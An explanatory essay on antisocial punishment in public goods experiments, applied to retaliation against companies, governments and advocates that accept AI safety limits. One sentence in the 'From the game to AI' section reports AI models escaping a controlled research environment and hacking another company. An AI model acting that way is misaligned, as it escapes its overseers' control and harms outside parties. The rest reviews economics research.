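# Antisocial punishment and retaliation against safety-constrained AI actors

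## What is antisocial punishment, and how could it apply to AI safety?

Antisocial punishment is when people spend their own money to harm someone who gave as much as they did, or more, to a shared fund. Economists have observed some people doing this in laboratory games. Suppose four players each hold 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, regardless of who put it there. Ruth puts in all 20, Omar and Lena put in 10 each, and Felix puts in nothing. The pot holds 40 tokens, so each player collects 16, which leaves Ruth with 16, Omar and Lena with 26 each, and Felix with 36. The players then see what the others gave, and each may spend tokens to reduce another player's total by three tokens for every one spent. Felix spends 2 tokens to deduct 6 from Ruth, which leaves him with 34 and her with 10.

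The four players are made up, but the rules come from *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the game with students in 16 places around the world and found some punishment of this kind in every one. Economists call it a public goods game. Each player may put tokens into a pot, the experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6, and everyone gets an equal share. A player who contributes a token gets back only 0.4 of it, so a player always earns more by keeping it. Yet if all four give everything, each ends with 32 tokens, and if nobody gives, each ends with 20. A player who contributes is called a cooperator, and one who does not is called a defector.

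If Ruth had paid to fine Felix, that would have been prosocial punishment, which means paying to harm someone who contributed less than oneself. Antisocial punishment, as Herrmann and colleagues define it, means paying to harm someone who contributed as much as oneself or more. Neither definition depends on motive. *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) instead applies the term to punishment of a group's highest contributors, while *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) reserves it for defectors who punish cooperators. If Omar fined Lena, who gave the same 10 tokens as he did, only Herrmann and colleagues' definition would cover it.

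B is the benefit that cooperation creates, C is the cost of cooperating, K is the cost of punishing, and P is the damage from being punished. For Ruth's gift, C is 20 and B is 32, shared among all four players. For Felix's fine, K is 2 and P is 6.

Suppose Ruth fines Felix in the next round and he fines her in return the round after. That is counter-punishment, which means punishing someone because they punished you. It is also antisocial punishment, because Ruth gave more than Felix. In the *I Dare You to Punish Me* experiment, contributors who punished defectors spent the most in the first round of punishment. In later rounds, spending was no longer related to who had contributed, and provocation began to matter. Retaliation is the broader term for harm imposed in response to what the target did, whether the target punished somebody or, in the case of AI, kept or demanded a safety limit.

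Punishment has its own free-rider problem. If Ruth pays to fine Felix and he becomes more generous, Omar and Lena share the gain without having paid for the fine, which makes them second-order free riders. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, cooperators who do not punish will displace those who do over time, leaving the group vulnerable to defectors again. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* lists possible retaliation among the reasons punishing is unattractive. Antisocial punishment has the same problem, because a defector who wants Ruth punished does best if Felix pays for it.

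### How behaviour spreads when people copy success

Evolutionary game theory can be used to study whether such behaviour lasts, by modelling how strategies spread or decline according to their payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that "evolution" here often means change in beliefs and norms rather than genes. People notice who is doing better and copy them, without needing to intend or work out the overall result. In the simplest version, a strategy's next share of the population equals its present share, times its payoff, divided by the average payoff. If half the population are cooperators like Ruth, who earn 16, and half are players like Felix, who earn 36, the average is 26. The cooperators' share then falls from 50% to 50 × 16/26, or about 31%, in one step. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*,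 gives an elementary proof that random copying of more successful players leads, in the limit, to the replicator equation, the continuous form of this rule.

Payoffs also change with the mix of strategies. The textbook example is the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals meet over a resource. Suppose the resource is worth 4 and an injury subtracts 8. Hawks fight until one of them is hurt, while doves retreat from hawks and share with other doves. A lone hawk among doves gets 4 at every meeting, while the doves average 2. Among hawks, the average hawk loses 2 per meeting, so a lone dove does better by getting nothing. Each strategy does well when it is rare, and the population settles at half hawks and half doves. Similarly, someone who fines every cooperator he meets pays K repeatedly where cooperators are common, and almost nothing once few of them are left. Salahshour notes that in many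 evolutionary models, letting antisocial punishers into the population undermines cooperation that prosocial punishment would otherwise have supported.

### From the game to AI

*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) applies the idea to politics, modelling a public that declines to defend democratic institutions and penalises those who do. The closest parallel in the laboratory literature is a player who opts out of the public goods game for a small fixed payoff, known as a loner, and then punishes the contributors.

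In AI, the contributor is a safety-constrained actor, meaning a company, government or person that gives something up or accepts a limit to make AI safer, or presses for such limits. OpenAI was one, at least briefly, in the summer of 2026. In July, its models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold while it added controls, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* An unconstrained actor is a competitor or other party that does not accept the limit in question. Each label applies only to a particular limit, so a company can be constrained on one matter and unconstrained on another.

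| Part in the game | Company | Government | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution (C) | Delays a release, pauses training or refuses a use | Passes a rule that may slow its own industry | Gives time, money or career prospects |
| Shared benefit (B) | Lower risk for rivals and the public | Lower risk at home and abroad | Lower risk for people who took no part |
| Punisher | A rival, customer or government that rejects the limit | A government without such a rule | A company, donor, official or private person who rejects the limit |
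| Cost of punishing (K) | Loss of a useful supplier, legal bills | Dearer imports, strained alliances | Campaign money, legal fees, time |
| Damage (P) | Lost contracts and customers | Lost exports or access to technology | Lost job, lost election, threats |

Models of AI competition cover much of the company column. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer who plays SAFE incurs a cost each round, while one who plays UNSAFE incurs none and moves faster toward a large prize. If a disaster occurs, the risk-takers lose their winnings. The model captures C well but B poorly, because the harm falls on whoever took the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to a public goods game, since its racing companies share a hazard that none of them fully bears. For governments, the *International AI Safety Report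 2026* (2026) describes a trade-off between advancing AI at home and adopting safety measures that could slow it down. The trade-off is most difficult when other countries seem not to be adopting comparable measures.

Felix gets 0.4 from every token Ruth gives, so he benefits from the generosity he punishes. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* makes the same point about punishers in the real experiments. The analogy to AI is therefore closest when the people who attack a cautious company or a strict regulator are among those the caution protects. They usually are when the danger is a large accident. The analogy is weaker when a rule protects only one country's citizens, because a foreign government that retaliates may get nothing from the rule.

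### The four-part test

A real event counts as antisocial punishment when all of these hold:

1. The target bears a cost or limit that benefits others.
2. The punisher bears less of that cost or limit than the target does.
3. The punisher pays something to do harm.
4. The harm is aimed at the target because of the limit.

This is stricter than the laboratory definition in two ways. First, the punisher must clearly contribute less than the target. Herrmann and colleagues also count fines between equal contributors, but outside a laboratory nobody can measure contributions precisely enough to call two of them equal. Second, there must be evidence that the target was punished for its safety limit. Laboratory studies don't need this condition because players know almost nothing about one another except what each gave, whereas a company has many features that might annoy a rival or a minister.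 The evidence can come from what the punisher said, when the harm came, or how the punisher treated similar companies that had no such limit.

Ordinary competition is not antisocial punishment. A company that skips safety testing, ships first and takes a careful rival's customers has defected and hurt the rival badly, but it hasn't punished the rival, because it would have done the same to any competitor. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the outcome as a race to the bottom, in which each company has reason to cut spending on responsible development to move faster, though all would be better off if they could cooperate. It also notes that firms in other industries sometimes sell below cost to push competitors out. Those firms are paying to do harm, but this would be antisocial punishment only if the seller chose its target because of the target's safety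 limits.

Lobbying that pays for itself doesn't count as antisocial punishment either. A company that spends $10 million to stop a law that would cost it $100 million is making an investment. Laboratory punishers may also hope to profit by changing how others behave, and prosocial punishers sometimes do. But if Felix's fine frightens Ruth into giving less, Felix's own share of the pot shrinks, whereas the company profits if its lobbying succeeds. Spending far more than it takes to stop the law, in order to make an example of its sponsor, is harder to classify. It depends on whether the company could reasonably expect to get the money back.

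Good-faith disagreement about whether a safety limit helps anyone also doesn't count as antisocial punishment, and this exclusion is the hardest to apply. In the experiment, the instructions tell participants that each unit contributed returns 0.4 units to every group member, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the benefits of AI safety.

### The dispute over whether safety limits are a public good

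A public good is open to everybody, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Clean air is the usual example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that AI safety has the same structure. A safer system protects people far beyond the company that built it, but the company pays the whole cost and cannot charge them for the protection, so companies and states are tempted to let others do the work. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) states that the safety of AI systems is a public good, though it leaves open how much safety work weakens a developer's competitive position, since customers may prefer safer products.

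Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that although a lower risk of disaster is a public good, like clean air, the means of achieving it often are not. Computing power, research money and skilled staff are scarce, and whoever holds them can keep others from using them. Some safety techniques also make systems more capable, which gives states a reason to keep those techniques to themselves.

Critics of AI rules dispute that companies campaigning for them are contributing to a public good. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the AI company Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture happens when a dominant company shapes the rules so that they protect it from competitors. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in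 the Washington Examiner, compares this to drug makers designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drugs reach the market. If safety rules work this way, a company that campaigns for them is taking from the other players rather than contributing to the pot, and retaliating against it is not antisocial.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in August 2026 that the company tries to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and favour smaller ones. He said many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending. Kahn agrees with him on the principle, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The exemptions address the concern reasonably well for start-ups, but less well for makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a model may be cheap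 to use and still powerful enough to fall under the rules. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models. Supporters of regulation can worry about regulatory capture too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI regulated but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution.

Sacks also argues that a federal AI agency would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Refusing to contribute because someone else won't is a familiar move in a public goods game, so this objection fits the view that safety is a public good. To deny that view, it would also have to claim that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will overtake them and leave everyone in more danger than before. Kahn answers that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and on marking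 AI-generated content. This is true, but it doesn't address that further claim, because labelling rules don't determine how fast a laboratory trains its next model.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Sacks was recommending product liability in place of an approval regime. This is a better argument than the charge of capture. If courts made developers pay for all the harm they caused, each company would invest the right amount in safety out of self-interest. But courts could not make them pay for all of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Courts would struggle to find the right defendant for such harms, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

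Much of the disagreement is about how large the risk is. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". In the model of *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), he would be right to object to rules if the risk were low enough, because fast, unsafe development would then leave society better off and punishing it would do harm. According to the same paper, the risk is hard to estimate because data is lacking.

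Punishment can enforce contributions even when they make the group poorer. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) reports a public goods game in which each unit put in the pot returned only 0.8 units to the group as a whole. Players gave an average of 0.7 units a round without punishment and 3.4 with it, and they earned less when punishment was allowed. High contributors did most of the punishing, much as they do in the ordinary game. The two games look alike from the outside, but whether high or low contributors are helping the group depends on the return on the pot. A critic who thinks AI rules make the group worse off, as contributions did in this experiment, sees the advocates of those rules as the people doing the damage.

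In real cases, much depends on which limit is at issue and who bears the burden. A company that pauses its own training bears the burden itself, and the pause meets the first condition if it lowers anyone else's risk, even slightly. If the same company recommends a licensing law for its whole industry, more evidence is needed to show that the law would reduce a risk to outsiders and that the company would bear a real share of the burden rather than leave most of it to its rivals.

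## What happens when people can punish the most generous contributors?

In most of the cities where Herrmann and colleagues ran their experiment, people gave more once they could fine one another, but contributions rose little or not at all where antisocial punishment was common. The researchers recruited 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and background, most of them strangers to one another. The students played in anonymous groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds without fines and ten with them. The stakes and the price of a fine were the same as in the example of Ruth and Felix. Each player could assign up to ten deduction points, at 1 token each, to each of the others, and nobody learned who had fined them.

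Suppose Ruth gives 15 tokens while Omar, Lena and Felix give 5 each. The pot holds 30, so each player collects 12, which leaves Ruth with 17 and the others with 27. Omar and Felix then spend 2 tokens each on fining Ruth. She loses 12 and ends with 5, while they end with 25 each. If Ruth had given 5, all four would have finished with 23, so her larger contribution gave each of the others 4 extra tokens. If Ruth responds to the fines by giving 5 instead of 15 in each of the nine remaining rounds, Omar and Felix each lose another 36 tokens, and Lena also loses 36 even though she fined nobody.

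Without fines, contributions fell over the ten rounds in almost every city. With fines, they held steady or rose, but their levels differed widely between cities. The table shows the average contributions that Herrmann and colleagues report, in tokens per round, ordered from the city with the least antisocial punishment to the city with the most.

| City | Without fines | With fines | Difference |
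|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
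| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

How much students gave without fines did little to predict how they responded to fines. When nobody could fine anyone, Melbourne's students gave the least, and Muscat's gave more than Boston's. With fines, cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower average contributions (the rank correlation was −0.90, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). The increase in contributions with fines was at least weakly significant in 11 of the 16 cities, and the change in the other five could have been chance. Earlier experiments with comparable rules in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase.

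Students in every city fined low contributors to a fairly similar extent. In all but one city, below-average contributors tended to give more after a fine, but the increase was smallest where antisocial punishment was heaviest. This may be partly because low contributors there had less to gain by giving more. Each extra token a player contributes leaves him 0.6 tokens worse off, so he recovers the loss only if the others deduct at least that much less from him. They are unlikely to do so where they fine high contributors about as heavily as low ones. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that students in some cities may have felt less ashamed when fined for giving little.

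Fines also destroy tokens. Yong (2008) reported in *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* that Boston's players took home more than 2.5 times as much as Muscat's. Contributions alone would have given Boston's players 30.8 tokens a round and Muscat's 25.9, so most of that gap must have come from fines and the cost of imposing them. If Yong's ratio is right, Muscat's players ended an average round with about 12 tokens at most, whereas each would have kept 20 if nobody had contributed or fined anyone.

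The same pattern appears among groups in the same city, so differences between countries do not fully explain it. Herrmann and colleagues compared 273 groups, controlling for how much each gave in the first round and how heavily it punished free riders. Each additional point of average antisocial punishment was associated with 2.2 fewer tokens contributed per later round, or 1.3 fewer when they also controlled for differences between cities.

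### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues used two national indicators to explain why some cities had so much more antisocial punishment than others. The first was the strength of a country's norms of civic cooperation, based on the World Values Survey, which asks people to rate on a ten-point scale how justifiable tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging are. Stronger disapproval indicates stronger norms. The second was a rule of law index, which runs from −2.5 to 2.5 and reflects confidence in contracts, the police and the courts. The countries in the experiment scored from −1.23 to 1.96 on this index.

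The researchers used these scores to predict how many deduction points each student assigned, controlling for everyone's contributions, the round and the student's background. Students from countries with weaker civic norms or a weaker rule of law fined equal and higher contributors more, and each relationship remained when the researchers held the other indicator constant. Students from countries with stronger civic norms also fined low contributors more heavily, but the rule of law was not significantly related to those fines. The researchers suggest that people who trust the courts have less use for revenge, and that people who condemn free riding have little reason to fine someone who contributes fairly.

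This is plausible, but the regressions do not show that weak courts or lax norms cause antisocial punishment. Countries with good courts differ from others in many ways, and antisocial punishment also varied with other national indicators, including a standard measure of individualism. Sixteen cities in 15 countries are too few to separate all these influences, especially since some of the countries, such as Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, are too similar to count as independent cases.

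The regression on antisocial punishment is also less precise than it looks. It contains 19,850 decisions, but its margins of error are calculated as if every group of four were independent, even though all the groups in a city share the same national scores. A causal test would need a change in courts or norms that was unrelated to how well people already cooperated. The results also can't be used to predict which governments or companies will retaliate, because they link national averages to the choices of students.

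The link between antisocial punishment and low contributions has more than one possible explanation. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) reports an experiment that varied how common cooperation was in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting. More cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, the reverse of the pattern across countries. The researchers suggest that low cooperation in some societies may be a result of antisocial punishment rather than its cause. That can't fully explain the 2008 data, because students in the cities that went on to spend most on antisocial punishment gave less from the first round with fines, before anyone had fined anyone. They may have expected antisocial punishment, or they may have been less willing to cooperate in that setting to begin with.

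In a commentary on the study, the economist Herbert Gintis proposed a political explanation. Six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment also ranked highly for civil liberties, political rights and press freedom, and he connected their habits of cooperation with democracy. Yong objected that China scores poorly on all three but still had relatively little antisocial punishment. Chengdu had the fifth lowest level of the 16 cities. Athens also fits Gintis's explanation poorly, because Greece was a democracy and only Muscat had more antisocial punishment.

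### Who fined whom

Antisocial punishment includes fines between equal contributors, so if Felix fines another player who also gave nothing, that fine goes into the same average as a fine on Ruth. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2017) made the data public, and other researchers have since reworked it. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, found that defectors fined other defectors more often than they fined cooperators. Some of the recorded antisocial punishment therefore fell on free riders.

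Andrews also found that giving more brought a player fewer fines in 14 of the cities and made no significant difference in the other two, Riyadh and Muscat. So even in Athens, a player could usually reduce his fines by giving more. The most generous players could still be fined, though, and students who gave 1 to 9 tokens were more willing to fine someone who had given all 20 than students who gave 10 to 19 were.

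A narrower measure, which economists call perverse punishment, counts only fines on people who gave more than their group's average. Fu and Putterman, in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, tested whether the differences between societies hold under this definition, and Andrews describes their results as similar to the original ones. The broad pattern doesn't seem to depend on how equal contributors are treated, although the amount of hostility toward generous people does.

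A high average level of antisocial punishment in a city could mean that everyone occasionally fines a cooperator or that a minority does it often. *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment* (Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni, 2019) used a statistical model to group students by how they behaved, without defining the types in advance, and found two types. About 65% of students fined only free riders, and 35% indiscriminately fined free riders and people who contributed as much as they did or more. The indiscriminate type made up 18% to 22% of students in the English-speaking, Protestant European and Confucian cities, and 44% to 59% in the Arabic-speaking and ex-communist ones. Both types fined free riders, which would explain why that kind of punishment varied so little between cities. Groups made up entirely of indiscriminate punishers earned 41% less than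 groups with none. The published version (Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni, 2020) set aside the 17.7% of students who never fined anyone and put the indiscriminate type at 30.3%.

The participants were all students, which makes the cities easier to compare, but it also means that a few dozen undergraduates represent each country. Bruhin and colleagues list 44 students for Athens, or eleven groups, and 40 for Melbourne. Most participants played the ten rounds without fines first, so they had already seen others free-ride before they could impose fines.

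Anonymity is a bigger problem for applying the results elsewhere. A student could fine Ruth without her finding out who did it, whereas people outside the laboratory can often identify whoever is harming them and respond. Anonymity may also have affected some cities more than others. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people in collectivist societies, who interact mostly within close-knit networks, may be quicker to see unknown players as outsiders. If so, the same students might treat generous friends or colleagues differently.

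### What later experiments found

In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) replicated the harmful effect in Southern Europe with a standard public goods game. They also ran a version in the same region in which the lowest contribution in the group determined what everyone received. In that version, punishment raised contributions substantially and left the groups better off. Generous players can't make up for a stingy one there, so everyone's earnings depend on getting the lowest contributor to give more.

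Evidence for the geographical pattern is mixed. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* (2016) compared Americans and Indians in a two-player game in which one player could steal from the other. Antisocial punishment was about ten times as high among the Indians. Neither the stakes nor the relative cost of punishing seemed to explain why results differed between studies.

*The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies* (Weber, Beranek and colleagues, 2021) reports a different result among 360 students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The students played a single round with fines, which rules out revenge for earlier rounds. The researchers expected more antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey, but they found very little in any of the four countries, and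 slightly less in Morocco and Turkey than in the United States and Britain.

Taking away the chance of revenge doesn't fully explain this, because earlier one-round experiments that Weber and colleagues reviewed did find antisocial punishment in Russia, though almost none in Switzerland. The 2021 fines were also weaker, removing 2 tokens for each token spent. The 2021 study did still find that countries differed in how people responded to the threat of fines. Contributions were higher with fines than without them in Britain (10.4 tokens against 7.9) and the United States (8.1 against 7.1), but not significantly so in Morocco or Turkey. Antisocial punishment can hardly explain this difference, since there was almost none. Weber and colleagues suggest that beliefs explain it instead, because British and American students expected others to give more and were more likely to expect fines for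 free riding. Some of the gap that the 2008 study attributed to antisocial punishment may have come from such expectations.

The largest recent experiment, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), changed the rules of the game rather than the country. It recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features, including group size, the number of rounds and the price of a fine. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group makes if nobody contributes and 1 is what it makes if everyone contributes everything.

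The effect of punishment varied widely around those averages. In a second wave, which ran each set of rules 8 to 12 times, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 under one set of rules and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 under another. The researchers recruited players in the same way throughout, so national culture probably doesn't explain the variation, and fines can evidently do a group serious harm without cultural differences. In the version that *Science* published in April 2026, Rand and his co-authors name communication as the most important factor in whether punishment helps. Communication also interacted with the other rules, since how much a longer game improved the effect of punishment depended on whether the players could talk to each other.

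## Why would anyone pay to punish a cooperator?

When Felix pays 2 tokens to take 6 from Ruth, he harms the player whose gifts have earned him the most. About 20% of punishment in such experiments falls on the most cooperative members of the group, according to The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*. Researchers have proposed at least six motives. A single fine rarely reveals which one was responsible, but each motive predicts something that would help distinguish it from the others. As before, K is the cost of a fine and P is the damage it does.

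| Motive | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Revenge | Fines follow an earlier fine and go to the person who imposed it |
| Resentment | Fines go to generous people who have fined nobody |
| Competition to be chosen | Fines on cooperators increase when somebody is about to pick a partner |
| Rivalry | Fines increase as P grows relative to K, and stop once P is no larger than K |
| Conformity | Players fine people who give much more than they do as well as people who give much less |
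| Suspicion of outsiders | Of two people who gave the same amount, the outsider gets the larger fine |

### Revenge

When fines are anonymous, players can only guess whom to retaliate against. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, removed that obstacle by adding a stage in which players could fine the people who had just fined them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all fines. Cooperators became less willing to fine free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did when nobody could fine anyone. An earlier version, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), reports that in groups whose members changed every round, just over half of the retaliations equaled the original fine and 13% exceeded it.

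A second chance to fine can also serve other purposes, such as punishing people who let free riders off. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, separated these uses by varying what 120 students in Rennes learned after the first set of fines. With one chance to fine, players gave an average of 15.5 of their 20 tokens. With a second chance, they gave 16.2 when they saw every fine except those on themselves, but 7.2 when they learned only who had fined them. In the latter case they earned about 19.9 tokens, almost the 20 they would have kept if nobody had given or fined anything. Only six groups played under each set of rules, but the drop from 15.5 to 7.2 was statistically significant.

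In another version, players had five chances to fine each other in each round and could see everything that happened. Fines took an average of 41% of their earnings from the pot and their own savings, not counting what they spent on fining others. In one group, a player who had given 15 tokens fined a player who had given 5. The low contributor fined him back, and they traded five fines in total before the round ended. Longer games don't seem to solve the problem. Engelmann and Nikiforakis let groups play for 30 rounds and found that earnings didn't rise over time when players could avenge fines.

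People may retaliate because they attribute bad motives to whoever fined them, which is the finding of *Experimental Evidence Shows That Negative Motive Attribution Drives Counter-Punishment*. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) asked bystanders to judge punishments and found that they favoured retaliation when the first fine was harsh.

Revenge explains well why a cooperator who fines others gets punished. It explains less well why players fine cooperators in the standard game, because some did so in the first round, before anyone had received a fine. Players also fined cooperators in the one-round Russian games. These cases don't completely rule out revenge. Everyone fines at the same moment, so a player who has contributed nothing may expect a fine from a cooperator and retaliate in advance.

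*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) reports a more direct test with 192 students in Haifa. Some played six rounds in the same group, while others never met the same player twice. If low contributors were taking revenge, they should have fined cooperators less when they faced new people each round. They spent about as much on these fines in both versions, and the fines a player received in one round did not predict how heavily that player fined cooperators in the next. The comparison is not very precise because only five sessions used changing groups.

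The same paper also examined the 16-city data, in which players who had been fined tended to impose more fines in the next round. This link was statistically significant in only two of the eight cities with low or moderate contributions and heavy antisocial punishment, Samara and Seoul. It was also significant in five cities where antisocial punishment was rare. Revenge is therefore common, but it can't be the main reason some cities had much more antisocial punishment than others.

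### Looking bad by comparison

Ruth may annoy Felix without ever fining him, because her contribution of 20 tokens makes his zero look worse. Psychologists call criticizing someone for this reason do-gooder derogation. Benoît Monin, who has studied it, attributes it partly to people expecting someone more moral to reproach them. In a release carried by Medical Xpress (2018), Pat Barclay, a psychologist at the University of Guelph, gives the example of people who do nothing for the environment and attack the motives of environmentalists.

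If people punish cooperators out of resentment, they should also target cooperators who have punished nobody. The best-known evidence is a 2010 study by Parks and Stone, described in *Homo homini lupus?* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013). American participants voted to expel the most selfish members of their group, but also those who gave a great deal and took little. Expelling a generous member leaves everyone else poorer, but the vote doesn't show whether people felt outshone. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* interprets the same study as evidence of conformity, because participants saw the generous members as breaking the norm.

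Generosity can also create an unwelcome debt. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In some societies, mostly those with strong gift-giving customs, a few people rejected offers of more than half. Someone who turns down 70 out of 100 loses 70 to cost the proposer 30. One suggested explanation, reported by Sylwester and colleagues, is that accepting would have left the recipient indebted and subordinate.

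Masclet and colleagues ran an experiment in which players could express disapproval of one another without affecting anyone's earnings. Players reprimanded low contributors but not cooperators, although cooperators did receive fines when fines cost money. This is a reason to doubt that low contributors punish cooperators mainly to express resentment, because a free reprimand should then have appealed to them. Sylwester and colleagues conclude that antisocial punishers want to reduce other people's earnings rather than change their behaviour. Another possible explanation for the lack of reprimands is that a player who has contributed nothing would feel foolish criticising someone for contributing a lot.

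Looking bad matters more when someone is choosing a partner. People usually cooperate more when others can accept or reject them as partners (Loustau, Glassman and colleagues, 2024), but a player can also improve his chances by making his rivals look worse. *Why Hate the Good Guy?* (Pleasant and Barclay, 2018) tested this with groups of four who played five rounds. The experimenters doubled whatever the players donated and shared it equally, and a player could pay $1 to deduct $3 from someone else. Half the groups had an observer, who watched each round and then chose one player for a second game in which both could earn more.

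In groups without an observer, donations rose from round to round and most fines went to people who gave little. With an observer, players fined cooperators much more often and donations did not rise. Pleasant and Barclay checked whether confusion, differences in donations or revenge for earlier fines could account for the difference, and concluded that they could not, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *“You’re Making Us Look Bad!”*

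This is the strongest evidence for any motive other than revenge, since the researchers varied the supposed cause and antisocial punishment changed with it. But the observer both watched people and chose among them, and being watched might by itself have made low contributors feel more ashamed. A third version, with an observer who watched but chose nobody, would separate the effect of resentment from that of competition. Competition also doesn't make people more eager to punish in general. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, 2022) looked at people who punish on someone else's behalf, which might advertise them as good partners, and found no such competition.

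### Rivalry over who earns more

Sylwester and colleagues argue that antisocial punishment is aggression driven by competition for status. If Felix cares about his position relative to Ruth, he can pay 2 tokens to fine her 6 and gain 4 on her. In general, paying K to fine someone P gains him P − K on his target but loses him K relative to everyone uninvolved, so rivalry makes most sense as a motive when he has one particular opponent in mind.

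Felix was already ahead of Ruth before he fined her. Before any fines, a player who gives less than another always earns more, so antisocial punishment usually widens an existing gap. A dislike of inequality therefore can't explain it, though that dislike may explain why people fine free riders. Bone and Raihani, in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge ...*, find that people punish partners who defect out of both revenge and a wish for equality. If rivalry explains antisocial punishment, the punisher must want a bigger lead.

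Some people give up money to come out ahead of others. In one experiment that Sylwester and colleagues review, giving a token to the pot earned the giver a net 0.43 tokens and every other player 1.43, yet a considerable number of players kept some of their tokens. In another, recipients of an unequal split could pay $1 to deduct as much as they liked from the person who had made it. Two-thirds of those who punished deducted more than they needed to make the two incomes equal.

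The price of a fine offers a cleaner test. When K equals P, a fine leaves the gap unchanged, and a rival has no reason to pay for it. Sylwester and colleagues compare three experiments that varied the price:

- In Switzerland, Falk and colleagues found that antisocial punishment was frequent when fines did more damage than they cost, and disappeared when the two were equal.
- Among Dutch speakers, Egas and Riedl found that fines on more cooperative players made up 28% of all punishment when P was three times K. The share was 18.5% and 22.3% in two versions where K and P were equal, and still 13% when a fine cost three times the damage it did.
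- In the United States, Carpenter found that free riders who fined cooperators took no account of the price.

Only the Swiss result fits rivalry exactly. The Dutch result suggests that rivalry explains some of the fines, but a player who pays 3 tokens to take 1 from Ruth loses 2 tokens relative to her, so that player must have another motive.

Some people will also harm a partner who has done nothing. In a Dutch experiment, participants who could destroy a partner's money without fear of retaliation did so in 40% of decisions. In Ukraine, the rate rose from about 11% to 25% when the partner could not easily tell what had caused the loss. Such people might fine Ruth regardless of what she gave. Part of this behavior may be due to the design of the experiments, in which destroying money was the only action available. When American players could pay to reward each other as well as to punish,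 they kept rewarding and almost stopped punishing.

### Conformity and suspicion of outsiders

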